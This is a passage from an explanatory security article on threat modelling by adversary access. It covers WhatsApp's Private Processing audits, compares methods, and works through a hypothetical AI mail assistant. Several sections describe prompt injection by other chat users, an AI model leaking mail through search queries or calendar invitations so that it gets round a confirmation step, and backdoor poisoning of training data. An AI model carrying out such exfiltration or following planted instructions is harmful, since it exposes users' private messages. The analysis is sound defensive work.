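Testers may also be using old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%, and they plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models. The Opus 4.6 results show that the setting matters too, since 200 failed attacks in a coding environment would have been a poor guide to the same model's behaviour with a graphical interface.

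The label "unreachable" has to be based on the product's design, such as the lack of any tool that opens the logs. A thousand failed attack emails would add little to that argument, but one successful email would refute it and probably reveal a connection missing from the diagram. After a failed test, the team should leave the label unchanged and record what the testers tried, from which position and how often.

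The testers should also keep the texts that failed. When the vendor changes the model, adds a tool or alters a setting, the testers can resend all the saved texts with little effort before they write new ones.

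## A full example: WhatsApp's private AI processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. A language model needs their unencrypted text to summarise unread messages, and phones aren't powerful enough to run the models that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, wants to use. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, which runs the models on Meta's own servers but is designed to prevent anyone at Meta from reading the messages. Meta has published the system's threat model, two outside audits and the terms of a bug bounty, so readers can see how an analysis by adversary access works on a real product.

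### How the phone gets a summary

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical computer, called the host, with others. The host's software can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the host's software from accessing it. Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that can do this.

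Attestation is signed evidence of what software such a machine is running. The AMD chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key unique to that chip. A phone can check the signature, but it can't tell from a fingerprint whether the software does what Meta says it does. Meta therefore submits the fingerprint of every approved version to a log that an outside company, Cloudflare, maintains and signs. The phone won't connect to a machine whose software fingerprint isn't in the log, and outside researchers can inspect the software that each entry identifies.

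A relay is a server that passes on encrypted requests it can't read. Another outside company, Fastly, runs the one for Private Processing and removes the sender's internet address. A request for a summary goes like this:

1. The phone gets an anonymous token, which shows that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user without showing which one.
2. It sends an encrypted request through Fastly's relay to Meta's gateway.
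3. The gateway checks the token and picks a confidential machine, without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone checks the machine's attestation and Cloudflare's signature.
5. The phone sends the messages, encrypted so that only the confidential machines can read them.
6. One model writes the summary, another checks that it meets Meta's standards, and the phone receives it. The machines keep no messages.

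Fastly knows who sent a request but can't read it. Meta doesn't know whose request it is, though it knows which machine handles it. An attacker who wants one particular person's messages should therefore have to compromise the whole system. Meta calls this property non-targetability.

### Three kinds of attacker or eight

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026) lists the same three types of attacker as the original announcement: insiders with access to Meta's infrastructure, third parties or suppliers with access to parts of it, and malicious users who target other users.

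Trail of Bits audited the product before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists eight types of attacker and describes what each can access. It also lists 15 threat scenarios that the product should withstand and seven that are out of scope, and names the attackers for each. The table shows how often each attacker appears.

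| Attacker | Access | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta engineers and contractors | Code, build systems, host machines, data centres | 12 | 3 |
| External attackers and researchers | The app and public files; the strongest can reroute internet traffic or demand data by law | 10 | 4 |
| Cloudflare employee | The signing system and the log | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer under a confidentiality agreement | Models and system prompts, but no running machines | 1 | 0 |
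| Fastly employee | Encrypted traffic and its routing | 0 | 1 |
| AMD and Nvidia staff | Chip firmware and attestation | 0 | 2 |
| WhatsApp user | The app | 0 | 1 |
| App store employee | Which versions of the app users get | 0 | 0 |

The columns add up to more than 15 and seven because many scenarios have several possible attackers.

Meta's engineers are the only attackers in five of the in-scope scenarios. They could get lasting physical access to the hosts, add malicious code to Meta's repositories, build a malicious machine image, submit its fingerprint to Cloudflare, or hide malicious non-model files in an image. Either engineers or external attackers could carry out six more: compromising encryption keys, rerouting traffic inside Meta, supplying malicious model weights, giving the confidential machine a false time, reading logs, and running programs alongside a user's request to collect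 timing information. In the twelfth scenario, an engineer, a reviewer or an outsider leaks the model's weights.

Two more scenarios apply only to outsiders, who steal employees' credentials in one and reroute traffic between phones, Fastly and Meta in the other. In the last scenario, a Cloudflare employee signs unauthorised software without help from anyone at Meta.

External attackers appear in ten scenarios partly because the list assumes they already have access that they would first have to steal. An outsider who can run programs on Meta's hosts has already broken in. Under the rule for stolen accounts in the mail assistant's analysis, that attacker belongs in the engineer's column, and the break-in counts as an additional step.

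Meta's category "third party or supply chain vendor" covers Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and Nvidia, although each can do something different. Fastly's staff can see who is making a request, Cloudflare's can make phones accept unapproved software, and AMD's could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Considering each company separately also makes gaps easier to spot. App store employees could give one person an altered version of WhatsApp, but neither list of scenarios includes them, since the only scenario about app distribution has an external attacker. Neither list includes a Fastly employee acting alone, but Meta's white paper does cover that case. It considers a relay that diverts one user's traffic to malicious machines, and explains that the relay would also need the private key to Meta's gateway.

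Meta's shorter list is better in one respect, because its third type, a user who targets *other users*, specifies the victim. The corresponding entry in the longer list describes what a malicious user can do with the app but not to whom, and that gap affected what the auditors left out.

### Prompt injection by another user

Hess and colleagues put prompt injection by a malicious user out of scope. They describe its purpose as getting past the model's safeguards or revealing its system prompt, neither of which has to harm anyone else. With this exclusion, WhatsApp users appear in none of the 15 in-scope scenarios, even though they are one of Meta's three types of attacker.

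A second audit, NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), reports an attack by one user on another, which it calls "Conversation Exfiltration Via Cross-User Prompt Injection". A participant in a chat can send a message that the model later reads when someone else asks for a summary. If the message makes the summary display a web address, the victim could lose some privacy. The harm is probably modest for summaries alone, because the service takes one batch of messages at a time and the attacker, as a member of the chat, can usually read those messages anyway. It would be more serious for a feature that combines an attacker's text with something the attacker can't see.

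Meta's white paper now lists prompt injection as a threat that could expose a user's messages in some uses. The stated defence is that features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else". But a later section describes an optional web search that does share data. The model writes a search query from the user's prompt and relevant parts of the conversation. The query leaves the confidential machine as plain text and goes to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company.

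Meta limits each prompt to five search queries of up to 100 characters, partly because of prompt injection. It doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can read them afterwards or turn search off. Together, the five queries can still carry 500 characters, which is enough for a password or a medical diagnosis. In an outcome table, "Part of a conversation reaches Meta" would be permitted by design whenever search is on. The entry for a hostile participant would depend on whether the model follows planted instructions.

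### The relay and the log must not collude with Meta

The second exclusion by Hess and colleagues is collusion, either by Fastly employees who help Meta's engineers identify users or by Cloudflare employees who help those engineers publish fraudulent entries in the log. The design assumes that neither will happen, which is known as a non-collusion assumption.

With Fastly's help, Meta's engineers could learn who was sending requests and direct a chosen person's requests to a particular machine, but they couldn't read the messages unless they had also compromised that machine. With Cloudflare's help, they could run malicious software that phones accept and researchers never see, and read any messages that reached it, but they couldn't choose whose. If both companies helped, Meta's engineers could read a chosen person's messages and leave little public trace. The arrangement would therefore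 be much weaker if one company ran both the relay and the log, which an analyst who had grouped Fastly and Cloudflare as "third parties" might not notice.

Hess and colleagues cite Fastly's contractual obligations, which they didn't review, as what stops it from helping with an attack. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare owe these obligations to Meta, not to WhatsApp's users, so the contract protects users from Meta only as long as Meta wants it to. They think the assurances ultimately rest on the damage to the two companies' reputations if anyone found out they had helped. That risk is a real deterrent for a company, but a weaker one for a single employee who is offered a bribe or receives a secret government order.

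Three of the four medium-severity findings show that Meta's engineers could originally have recognised a person's requests without Fastly's help. Phones encrypted their requests with a public key that they downloaded from Meta. If Meta had given one person a different key from everyone else, it could have recognised that person's requests by the key, even though Fastly had removed the internet address. Meta could have done the same with the key for the anonymous tokens. Engineers could also have given the target a faulty token and watched for the request that failed.

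Meta fixed all three. Phones now get both keys through Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same ones. Phones also check a mathematical proof that each token is valid. Distributing the keys gives Fastly a second job but doesn't create a new dangerous group, since Fastly and Meta together could already identify users.

By October 2026, the relay no longer hid the sender in every case. The phone still goes through Fastly while Meta's systems choose a machine, but for some features, later requests travel directly over Meta's network, which may show Meta the user's internet address. To keep itself from steering a person to a particular machine, Meta relies on random selection, limits on retries and a minimum number of machines to choose from. These measures may well preserve non-targetability, but Meta's staff may learn, without Fastly's help, who uses those features. An outcome table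 therefore needs separate rows for "learning who made a request" and "choosing which machine handles it".

### Physical attacks on the chips

The third exclusion covers specialised physical attacks on production machines in Meta's data centres. An attacker can disturb a chip's power supply until the chip makes a mistake they can exploit, or deduce secrets from physical signals such as its power use. AMD doesn't design its chips to resist all such attacks, so Meta can't promise much more protection than the chips provide.

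This exclusion is based on the attacker's technique. A Meta engineer with lasting physical access to the hosts is in scope, even if they connect a fake graphics chip, but the same engineer is out of scope if they tamper with the processor's power. Readers therefore can't get a simple answer from the two lists about whether a data centre technician could read messages.

In an appendix that goes beyond the audit's required scope, Hess and colleagues describe cheap published attacks on two older generations of AMD processors. They recommend newer chips, locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals, and switches that cut the power when someone opens the case. NCC Group's team, by contrast, judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public log includes each chip's identity, because such attacks require physical access, special tools and a lot of expertise. Logging identities is a good defence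 against a chip that someone attacked elsewhere, but it does little against a technician who attacks one of Meta's own chips, whose identity is already in the log.

Meta has since made at least one physical attack more relevant. The version NCC Group reviewed used a single graphics chip for each model, and the team warned that data passing between chips could be vulnerable. According to the October 2026 white paper, some uses need several chips, and current hardware doesn't encrypt the connection between them. Meta considers the risk partly mitigated because the connection is very fast and nobody sells equipment for intercepting it.

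### Eight serious findings, all for insiders

Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit, in February 2025, with full access to the source code. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings. The fix review gives their status:

| Status | High | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
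| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

The audit is inconsistent about one low-severity finding, a way to rename private files without changing their fingerprint. The executive summary lists it as resolved, but the detailed fix review lists it as unresolved and includes Meta's explanation of why the attack would be difficult.

Each of the eight high-severity findings comes with an example attack. The attacker works for Meta in every example, but the attackers need quite different kinds of access.

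| Finding | Who at Meta could use it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Phones accept an old attestation | Someone who can change network settings and has attacked a purchased AMD chip | Resolved |
| Outdated chip firmware can claim to be up to date | Someone who can change network settings and has an old AMD chip | Resolved |
| Phones don't check that the chip belongs to Meta | Someone who can change network settings and has a key stolen from any AMD chip | Partly resolved |
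| A settings file can load malicious code | Someone who can log in to the host | Resolved |
| The host can add fake devices that read protected memory | Someone with administrator rights on the host | Resolved |
| Reviewers can't rebuild the software from source | Someone who can replace the stored start-up program and launch machines | Partly resolved |
| Phones accept entries from unmonitored test logs | Someone who can write to a test log and deploy machines | Resolved |
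| The machine doesn't check that its graphics chip is genuine | Someone who can attach a device to the host | Resolved |

An outsider who stole the right employee's credentials could use most of them too.

The list of eight attackers is therefore least detailed in the entry that matters most, "Meta engineers and contractors". This entry includes people who can change the network, administer hosts, build the software or work in data centres, and few employees are likely to have all of this access. Under the rule for splitting adversaries, these groups need separate columns, because a host administrator could have used the settings file but perhaps not the stolen key, and the fixes differ. The auditors make such a split in one of the minor findings. They note that an engineer who can both change how traffic reaches data centres and read the logs at each end could narrow down which requests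 come from a particular person, and they recommend that Meta never give both sets of permissions to the same employee.

### Malicious code that the fingerprint missed

The settings-file problem arose because the fingerprint didn't cover everything the machine loaded.

1. The chip took the fingerprint of the machine's software.
2. The machine then read a disk of settings from the host, which the fingerprint didn't include.
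3. One file on the disk set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. Linux has a variable that tells a program to load extra code.
4. An engineer with access to the host could replace the disk with one that set this variable and contained the code.
5. The machine ran the engineer's code with full privileges, and could send messages out through its logs.

The phone couldn't detect any of this because the attestation was genuine. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts their values to 50 simple characters. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that, in general, developers should either include an input in the measurement or treat it as hostile. In terms of an access table, the host's administrator could write to the settings disk, which nobody had treated as a separate part.

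### An attestation that never went stale

The attacker who exploits old attestations starts outside Meta's data centres. Each attestation showed that a particular encryption key belonged to a genuine confidential machine, but it contained nothing from the phone's current connection, so the attacker could reuse it.

An engineer could buy an ordinary AMD server chip, run Meta's real software on it, and attack its memory in private until they extracted the key. The attack might be noisy and unreliable, but it would need to work only once. The engineer would then put a computer inside Meta's network, between the gateway and the confidential machines. That computer would present the stolen key and its attestation to phones, read their messages, and forward them to the real service so that users still got their summaries.

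Phones now send a random value that the chip has to include in its signed report, so each report works for only one connection. This didn't give phones a firm way to tell whether the chip was Meta's, so Meta also publishes the identities of its authorised chips in a log. The auditors counted the log as a partial fix because outsiders can't confirm that the listed chips are sound.

Trail of Bits' later account makes this attack sound easier than it was, describing an attacker who runs a fake server "anywhere in the world" and receives the messages of every user who connects. But NCC Group's report explains that phones send their requests in an outer layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove. The attacker therefore needed both the stolen key, which anyone with a suitable chip might obtain, and a position behind the gateway, which few people had. An attack tree would have shown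 that both were required by joining them with an AND node.

The auditors excluded only physical attacks on machines in Meta's data centres, so this attack stayed in scope. If they had excluded just "physical attacks", without naming a location, they might have missed that an insider could do the physical part at home.

### Detecting bad software after the fact

One of the two partly resolved high-severity findings concerns a limit of the public log. The log doesn't prevent a group of Meta's engineers from approving malicious software. It only leaves a record so that someone can discover it later, a standard Hess and colleagues call "eventual transparency".

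Detection works only if reviewers can understand what they are inspecting. In the auditors' example, a developer replaces the program that starts the machine with one that checks only four bytes of a 32-byte fingerprint. The replacement behaves normally in tests, so reviewers are unlikely to notice, and the developer can later create a malicious file that matches the four bytes. Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each component comes from. At the time of the fix review, outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete software from source and compare the result.

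Detection can also be slow. Meta may delay releasing software that contains confidential security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. It keeps models and system prompts private, so only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can examine them.

### A second audit that started from promises

NCC Group spent almost twice as long on its review, 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, according to its *Public Report* (2025). The team included Brauchler, who recommends treating models as threat actors. The team reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development.

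Bakos Lang and colleagues tested seven promises that Meta wanted to make, rather than starting from attackers. Meta promises, for example, that the service keeps no messages and that nobody can use them for another purpose. Such promises are close to outcomes, and they led the team to ask whether Meta could send messages to the service without the user's consent, a possibility that none of Trail of Bits' scenarios covers. The team read the code of both phone apps and confirmed that only the user can start a summary.

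Both audits found that Meta could give individual users their own encryption keys, that phones didn't properly check the chip's security updates, and that the length of an encrypted response could reveal something about it. They disagree about how serious some problems are. NCC Group's three most notable findings include log entries that never expired, which would have let Meta run old software with known flaws, but Trail of Bits rated the same problem informational.

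Another of NCC Group's top three findings was that the host could give the confidential machine extra network connections, through which messages might leak. Trail of Bits' 28 findings include neither this problem nor prompt injection between users. The two teams, which used different methods and spent about 175 working days in total, found different problems, so there may be others that neither found.

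### What Meta pays for

Meta's bug bounty has different rates for attackers outside and inside the company. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* bounty terms, the maximum payments are:

| Type of vulnerability | External attack | Internal attack only |
|---|---|---|
| Running code in the confidential machine | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Gaining higher privileges | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Leaking data | $150,000 | $50,000 |
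| Keeping access to a workload | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Meta is unusual in basing its bounties on the attacker's position. There is a good argument for paying more for external attacks, because far more people can attempt them. But the product's main promise is that Meta itself can't read the messages, and all eight of Trail of Bits' high-severity examples involve insiders. Similar discoveries today would probably earn the lower rates. Researchers choosing between a $300,000 flaw and a $50,000 one will mostly look for the first, so the attacks that users are least able to detect will get less outside scrutiny. Paying the same for any flaw that exposes messages would fit the promise better.

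### Threats that share an outcome

The bounty's categories are also mostly techniques. Running code in the machine, for example, is a way to cause a harm such as leaking data. Meta's white paper has the same problem. It groups threats by the part of the system they affect, and its tables list the outcome "Logging data disclosure" alongside the techniques "Prompt injection" and "Image rollback attacks".

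Trail of Bits' scenarios also mix access with outcomes. "Obtains persistent physical access" describes where an attack starts, and rerouting traffic is an intermediate step. Of the 15 in-scope scenarios, only the leak of model weights is clearly a harmful outcome, and it harms Meta more than any user. None of them describes the outcome the product exists to prevent, which is someone at Meta reading a user's messages.

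This affects how serious the remaining problems look. Four of the eight unresolved findings could help Meta's staff to single out users:

- Traffic from one region can be sent to one data centre.
- The app can record sensitive data, such as its anonymous token, in logs that engineers can read.
- Meta collects details about phones and usage that could help match a request to a person.
- A specially trained model could give very long answers when messages contain certain words, and an observer could see the length despite the encryption.

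The auditors rated each of the four findings low or informational, and Meta gave a reason for leaving each one in place. Each decision looks reasonable on its own. But an engineer could combine several of the findings, as the auditors suggest for the regional traffic and the usage details. If an outcome table had a row for "Meta's staff identify who made a request", all four would appear in the same cell, and somebody would have to judge them together.

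A participant in a group chat might plant text that makes the summary leave out a warning or misreport what someone agreed to. Neither Meta's threat tables nor Trail of Bits' scenarios include a user who relies on a false summary. The confidential hardware, the relay and the log wouldn't help, because every part of the system would be working as Meta intended.

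## How the method compares with others and how it fails

Researchers have compared several threat modelling methods by experiment, though apparently never analysis by adversary access. The nearest evidence comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), which compared three methods in 2015 and 2016:

- *STRIDE* is a checklist of six kinds of threat that analysts apply to the parts of a data flow diagram: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.
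- *Security Cards* is a deck of cards for brainstorming about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about the people an attack could harm.
- *Persona non Grata* asks a team to invent unwelcome users in detail, with motives, goals and skills, and to work out how each would misuse the product.

### More consistent, but narrower

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a study of more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone system, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the teams' threats with a list drawn up by professionals. The table combines Mead's results with the summary in CMU's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*.

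| Method | Teams | Types of threat found | False alarms | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Fewer than with Security Cards | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all, across all the teams | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Only some | Few | Highest |

Teams that started from attackers found a narrower set of threats than teams that used STRIDE, but the threats they found varied little from team to team. With STRIDE, the results seemed to depend more on who was in the team.

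No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Security Cards came close to complete coverage only when its teams' lists were combined, because the teams found different threats. The scoring also favours conventional answers. Mead acknowledges that a threat missing from the professionals' list might be a false alarm or just unusual.

Persona non Grata considers an attacker's motives, which analysis by access leaves out. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment and then failed to get a job with the municipality. Mike steals a control computer and a radio, and orders pumping stations to release sewage into parks and rivers. The story follows a real attack in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. An analyst working by access would ignore Mike's bitterness, record that anyone with the right radio can command the pumping stations, and then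 ask what else such a person could do. Analysis by access might be less narrow than Persona non Grata, since the analyst checks every asset and not just the ones that would interest Mike, but nobody has tested that.

The institute later combined the three methods into a hybrid. Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, reports a trial of it on a real, medium-sized project, but the researchers had adapted the hybrid to suit the project's managers and couldn't draw general conclusions.

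### Later experiments

Later work hasn't settled which method is best. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an earlier experiment because past results were inconclusive and gave practitioners little evidence for choosing a technique. STRIDE had been in use for over a decade before Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how much effort it took and how effective it was with 57 master's students. They knew of no earlier study that had done so.

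Some experiments measure whether people find a threat diagram acceptable, though a diagram they like may still miss threats. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), 38 bachelor's students tried three kinds of diagram and found two of them, attack-defence trees and CORAS diagrams, broadly acceptable.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool for AI systems that reads the assets from a diagram and suggests threats from published catalogues. Participants used it to recreate a threat model that security and data science experts had made for a healthcare platform, and the experts assessed the results. The researchers concluded that the tool supports threat identification effectively. But no group used a rival method, so the experiment can't show whether starting from assets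 is better than starting from adversaries. The researchers also admit that nobody can prove the experts' model was complete. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes a more general form of this problem, which is that there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model.

A team that uses two methods on its own product can still find outcomes that one method alone would miss. For example, STRIDE's "repudiation" heading covers an outcome missing from the mail assistant's table, in which an employee sends an abusive email and blames the assistant. The vendor can't determine who wrote the email unless its logs separate what the employee typed from what the model wrote.

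Comparing two lists made separately also gives a rough estimate of how many outcomes both analysts missed. Suppose one analyst uses STRIDE and lists 12 outcomes, another works by adversary access and lists 10, and six outcomes appear on both lists. The first analyst found six of the second's 10, which suggests the first analyst found about 60% of all the outcomes. The total would then be 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two analysts have 16 between them, so about four are missing. This assumes all outcomes are equally easy to find. In practice both analysts will spot the obvious ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

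### Shostack's case against starting with attackers

Shostack has argued since at least 2008 that "think like an attacker" is bad advice. Most people don't know what matters to an attacker or how an attacker spends the day, according to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2016), he agrees with a former colleague that such guidance gives developers nothing they can act on. *Think Like An Attacker?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) recommends that engineers start from the design of their software, which they do know.

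The objection also applies to estimates of likelihood. Some guides to AI risk tell readers to estimate how likely an attacker is to do something. Shostack's post on strategy for threat modeling AI gives this as an example of a task that can't be completed, and the reader assigned to it may know no more than the guide's writers. A meeting that begins with attackers' motives can easily turn into an argument about whether anyone would bother to attack.

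Lists of attackers also have gaps, so a team that works from one may miss attackers its author left out. *Attacker Lists* (Shostack, 2014) reproduces four such lists. In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack notes that every serious list he had found left out children, who are good at getting round limits on screen time, and family members in general, especially former partners. Slides from a 2017 course by the Software Engineering Institute, however, do include parents, children and "ex-friends".

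Analysis by adversary access avoids much of this. An analyst can check the product's permissions to find out whether a signed-in user can edit a shared document, without guessing the user's motive. That means starting with the software design, as Shostack wants engineers to do. A student team in one of the institute's drone exercises might invent an angry engineer and an angry activist. Their anger is irrelevant to an access analysis, but it matters that the engineer can probably change the drone's software.

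The merging rule can hide a harm when an intruder uses the victim's account. Suppose an employee's former partner knows the employee's password and asks the mail assistant to summarise everything from the employee's lawyer. The rule puts a password thief in the signed-in user's column, where reading one's own mail is "permitted by design", so the harm doesn't appear in the table. The rule works only if the outcome is worded to identify the victim. A former partner can bring about "someone other than the employee reads the employee's mail" by using the assistant this way, but the employee can't, so the two need separate columns.

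The diagram can also be incomplete or unavailable. A customer judging the mail assistant can't see whether production machines hold the mailbox keys. Shostack's *Who are "we?" Power Centers in Threat Modeling* (2025) examines this difference between people who create a system and people who analyse it from outside, such as researchers or consumers comparing products. An outsider can draw the parts they know about and mark the rest as assumptions, but much of the vendor engineer's column will be guesswork.

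Motives also matter again when the team ranks the threats, because an access analysis can show that 30 engineers could copy the logs but not how many would. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives* advises most readers of reports on attacker groups to use the technical facts and at most skim the analysis of the perpetrators. For an access analysis, the most useful fact in such a report is what the attackers could reach before the attack.

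### The case for starting with assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel object to analysing one attack and one product at a time. An analyst who maps an attack's steps onto a product has to go through the product again for the next attack, and often can't reuse the work for another product. AI makes this worse because developers build on other companies' models and datasets, often without being able to see how they were made.

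One proposal is to keep two records. The first lists what adversaries could do to each type of AI asset in a product, such as its training data, inputs and model parameters. The second lists, for each known attack, the least control an attacker needs over each asset. For a backdoor attack, in which a secret trigger makes a model misbehave, the attacker must be able to add examples to the training data and later put the trigger into the model's input. A program compares the two records to find which attacks are possible. The second record serves every product, and when researchers publish a new attack, the team adds it there without analysing the product again.

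This argument is good against starting from attack techniques but weaker against starting from access. The first record still covers only one product, so somebody has to redo it for the next. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also say that defenders should identify the outcomes for each adversary separately where an adversary's capabilities depend on their access. An access table could therefore supply much of their first record.

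Their second record is worth borrowing, because a company could work out once what access each technique requires and use the result for all its products. The company has to keep the adversaries separate when comparing the records, though. If one person can add training examples and a different person controls the input, a merged list makes the backdoor look possible for a single attacker. In the mail assistant's case, a single attacker might be able to do both. If the vendor trains new models on its logs, an outside author could send one email that ends up in the training data and a later one that contains the trigger.

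The reply only partly works for shared components. Suppose the vendor also sells a customer service chatbot that uses the same model file. The model supplier has the same access to the weights in both analyses, so the vendor can copy that entry, but the outcomes differ because one product can send email and the other can perhaps issue refunds. This is manageable with two products, but a company with 50 would need an index of which analyses depend on which component, and one change to the model could require the company to revisit every analysis.

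Starting from assets also has critics. According to Shostack + Friends Blog (2014), discussing assets often doesn't improve threat modelling, and it helps less the closer people are to the code. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* (Braiterman, Shostack and colleagues) warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries, assets or techniques. In *Threat Modeling: Evaluation and Recommendations*, written for the Software Engineering Institute, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) reviewed 12 methods. They found that none could cover all potential threats, so they recommend combining several.

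### How to tell that an analysis has failed

An incident that fits no column is the clearest sign of a missing adversary. Suppose a manager's secretary, who has permission to open the manager's mailbox, uses the assistant to find out about planned redundancies. The secretary isn't an outside author, and the signed-in user's column covers only people reading their own mail. The team should add a column for delegates and check what else delegates could do. It can also look for missing adversaries before it has an incident of its own, by trying to place a few published attacks on similar products in the existing columns.

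If two adversaries have the same outcomes and the same controls, the analyst may have copied a column. Copying can be a legitimate shortcut, but it's easy to forget to check afterwards what the extra access adds. The analyst should pick something that only one adversary can reach and try to name a harm that depends on it. For the customer administrator, that might be the ability to connect a confidential document store to the assistant. If the analyst finds no such harm, and the outcomes are specific enough to show a difference, the two adversaries can share a column.

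Listing a technique as an outcome is a hard mistake to notice, because the table looks better after every fix. Suppose one row reads "The assistant shows a picture whose address contains an employee's mail". The vendor blocks outside pictures and marks the row as solved, but the model can still leak the mail by putting it into a web search. The team can recognize the mistake when a fix removes the listed outcome but leaves the victim no safer. Before approving a fix, the team should ask what the attacker would try next, and whether the row would still cover the harm if that worked.

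The analysis can also go out of date. When a developer gives the assistant a new tool or connects a new data source, an entry that used to be right can become wrong. "Unreachable" entries are especially vulnerable because they depend on a connection not existing. The vendor can catch many such changes automatically by saving a list of the model's tools and their permissions with the analysis, and blocking any release with a different list until someone has reviewed it. This won't detect changes outside the vendor's systems, such as a customer letting contractors edit shared documents.

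### What should reopen the analysis

Shevchenko and colleagues say that some steps of threat modelling must be repeated when the system changes, even after delivery. For the mail assistant, these changes matter most:

| Change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| The model gets a new tool, or an existing tool gets wider permissions | Every way that data can leave the product |
| The model starts reading a new kind of content | Who can write that content |
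| A new kind of user appears, or a role gains permissions | Whether that person needs a separate column |
| The vendor adds or replaces a supplier | What the supplier's component can read and change |
| The vendor changes the model or moves it to another host | Who can reach the weights, and which techniques the team dropped because of the old model's limits |
| Someone weakens a control or grants an exception | Every entry that names the control |
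| Two services start sharing a component | What adversaries could do by pooling their access |
| The logs hold more data, or the vendor starts training on them | Entries marked "unreachable" |
| An incident or test contradicts an entry | The whole column |

When a technique catalogue is updated, analysts need to do only the reverse pass described earlier. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose going further by having a language model regenerate the threat model whenever someone adds a component, for people to review at their next session. This could prevent an analysis from becoming outdated without anyone noticing, provided the reviewers can see which entries changed. They probably wouldn't read a complete new document every week.

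### Adding a calendar connector

Suppose the vendor has closed the picture and search routes, so an outside author can get mail out only if the confirmation step or the address rule fails. The vendor then buys a calendar connector from a second supplier. The connector lets the assistant read an employee's calendar, create and change events, and invite people to them.

The access table gets a new row for calendars. An outside author can write to a calendar by sending an invitation, if the calendar shows invitations before anyone accepts them. A signed-in user can read and write their own calendar, and an administrator controls the connection. The vendor engineer can read and write all calendars if production machines hold the keys. The new supplier can read and write whatever its connector carries, but can't read mail. The mail connector's supplier has access to mail but not calendars, so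 the two suppliers need separate columns.

The analyst then looks at how data can leave. The model can copy an email into an event description and invite an outside address, and the calendar service will send the text with the invitation. The confirmation step doesn't appear, because it covers only the tool that sends email. The new feature has therefore created a way around the confirmation step without changing the step itself.

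The calendar also makes new outcomes possible. The assistant can now move a meeting, whereas before it couldn't change anything that already existed. Calendars show where people will be, and many events contain a link to a video call. If the link works without a login, anyone who reads the calendar can join the call, so the analyst has to add a rule for this added access and repeat the computation.

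| Outcome | Outside author, before | Outside author, after |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's mail reaches someone outside the company | Confirmation or address rule | No control |
| An employee misses a meeting because someone moved it | Not possible through the assistant | No control |
| A stranger learns where an employee will be | Only from leaked mail | No control |
| A stranger listens to an internal video call | Only from leaked mail | No control, if the link needs no login |
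| A company's stored requests reach an outsider | Unreachable | Unreachable |

Requiring confirmation for any event with an outside guest would restore the first entry to its old value and put the same controls in the way of the third and fourth. It wouldn't stop the assistant from moving meetings. That would take a separate confirmation or a tool that can only create events. *Starting the Threat Modeling Project*, a section of Shostack's 2014 book, recommends also looking at how an attacker would bypass a new defence. The model might write a long event description with the stolen text at the end, where a small confirmation box would cut it off, so the box should show the whole description or limit its length.

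The new supplier can learn where employees will be without involving the model, so confirmation makes no difference to that column. The vendor could ask for a connector that runs in the customer's own systems, or accept the risk and tell customers about it.

### How much work this takes

Published figures on effort are rough. Shevchenko and colleagues rate the time and effort as high for STRIDE and medium for Persona non Grata and Security Cards, but they don't give hours. The two WhatsApp audits together took about 175 working days, but much of that went on reading code and looking for flaws.

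The Software Engineering Institute gives a better guide to how large a table can get, warning that Trike's matrix becomes difficult to use with more than 12 actors and 12 assets, or 144 cells. The mail assistant's original outcome table has 40 entries. The calendar connector adds one column and three rows, bringing the total to 66.

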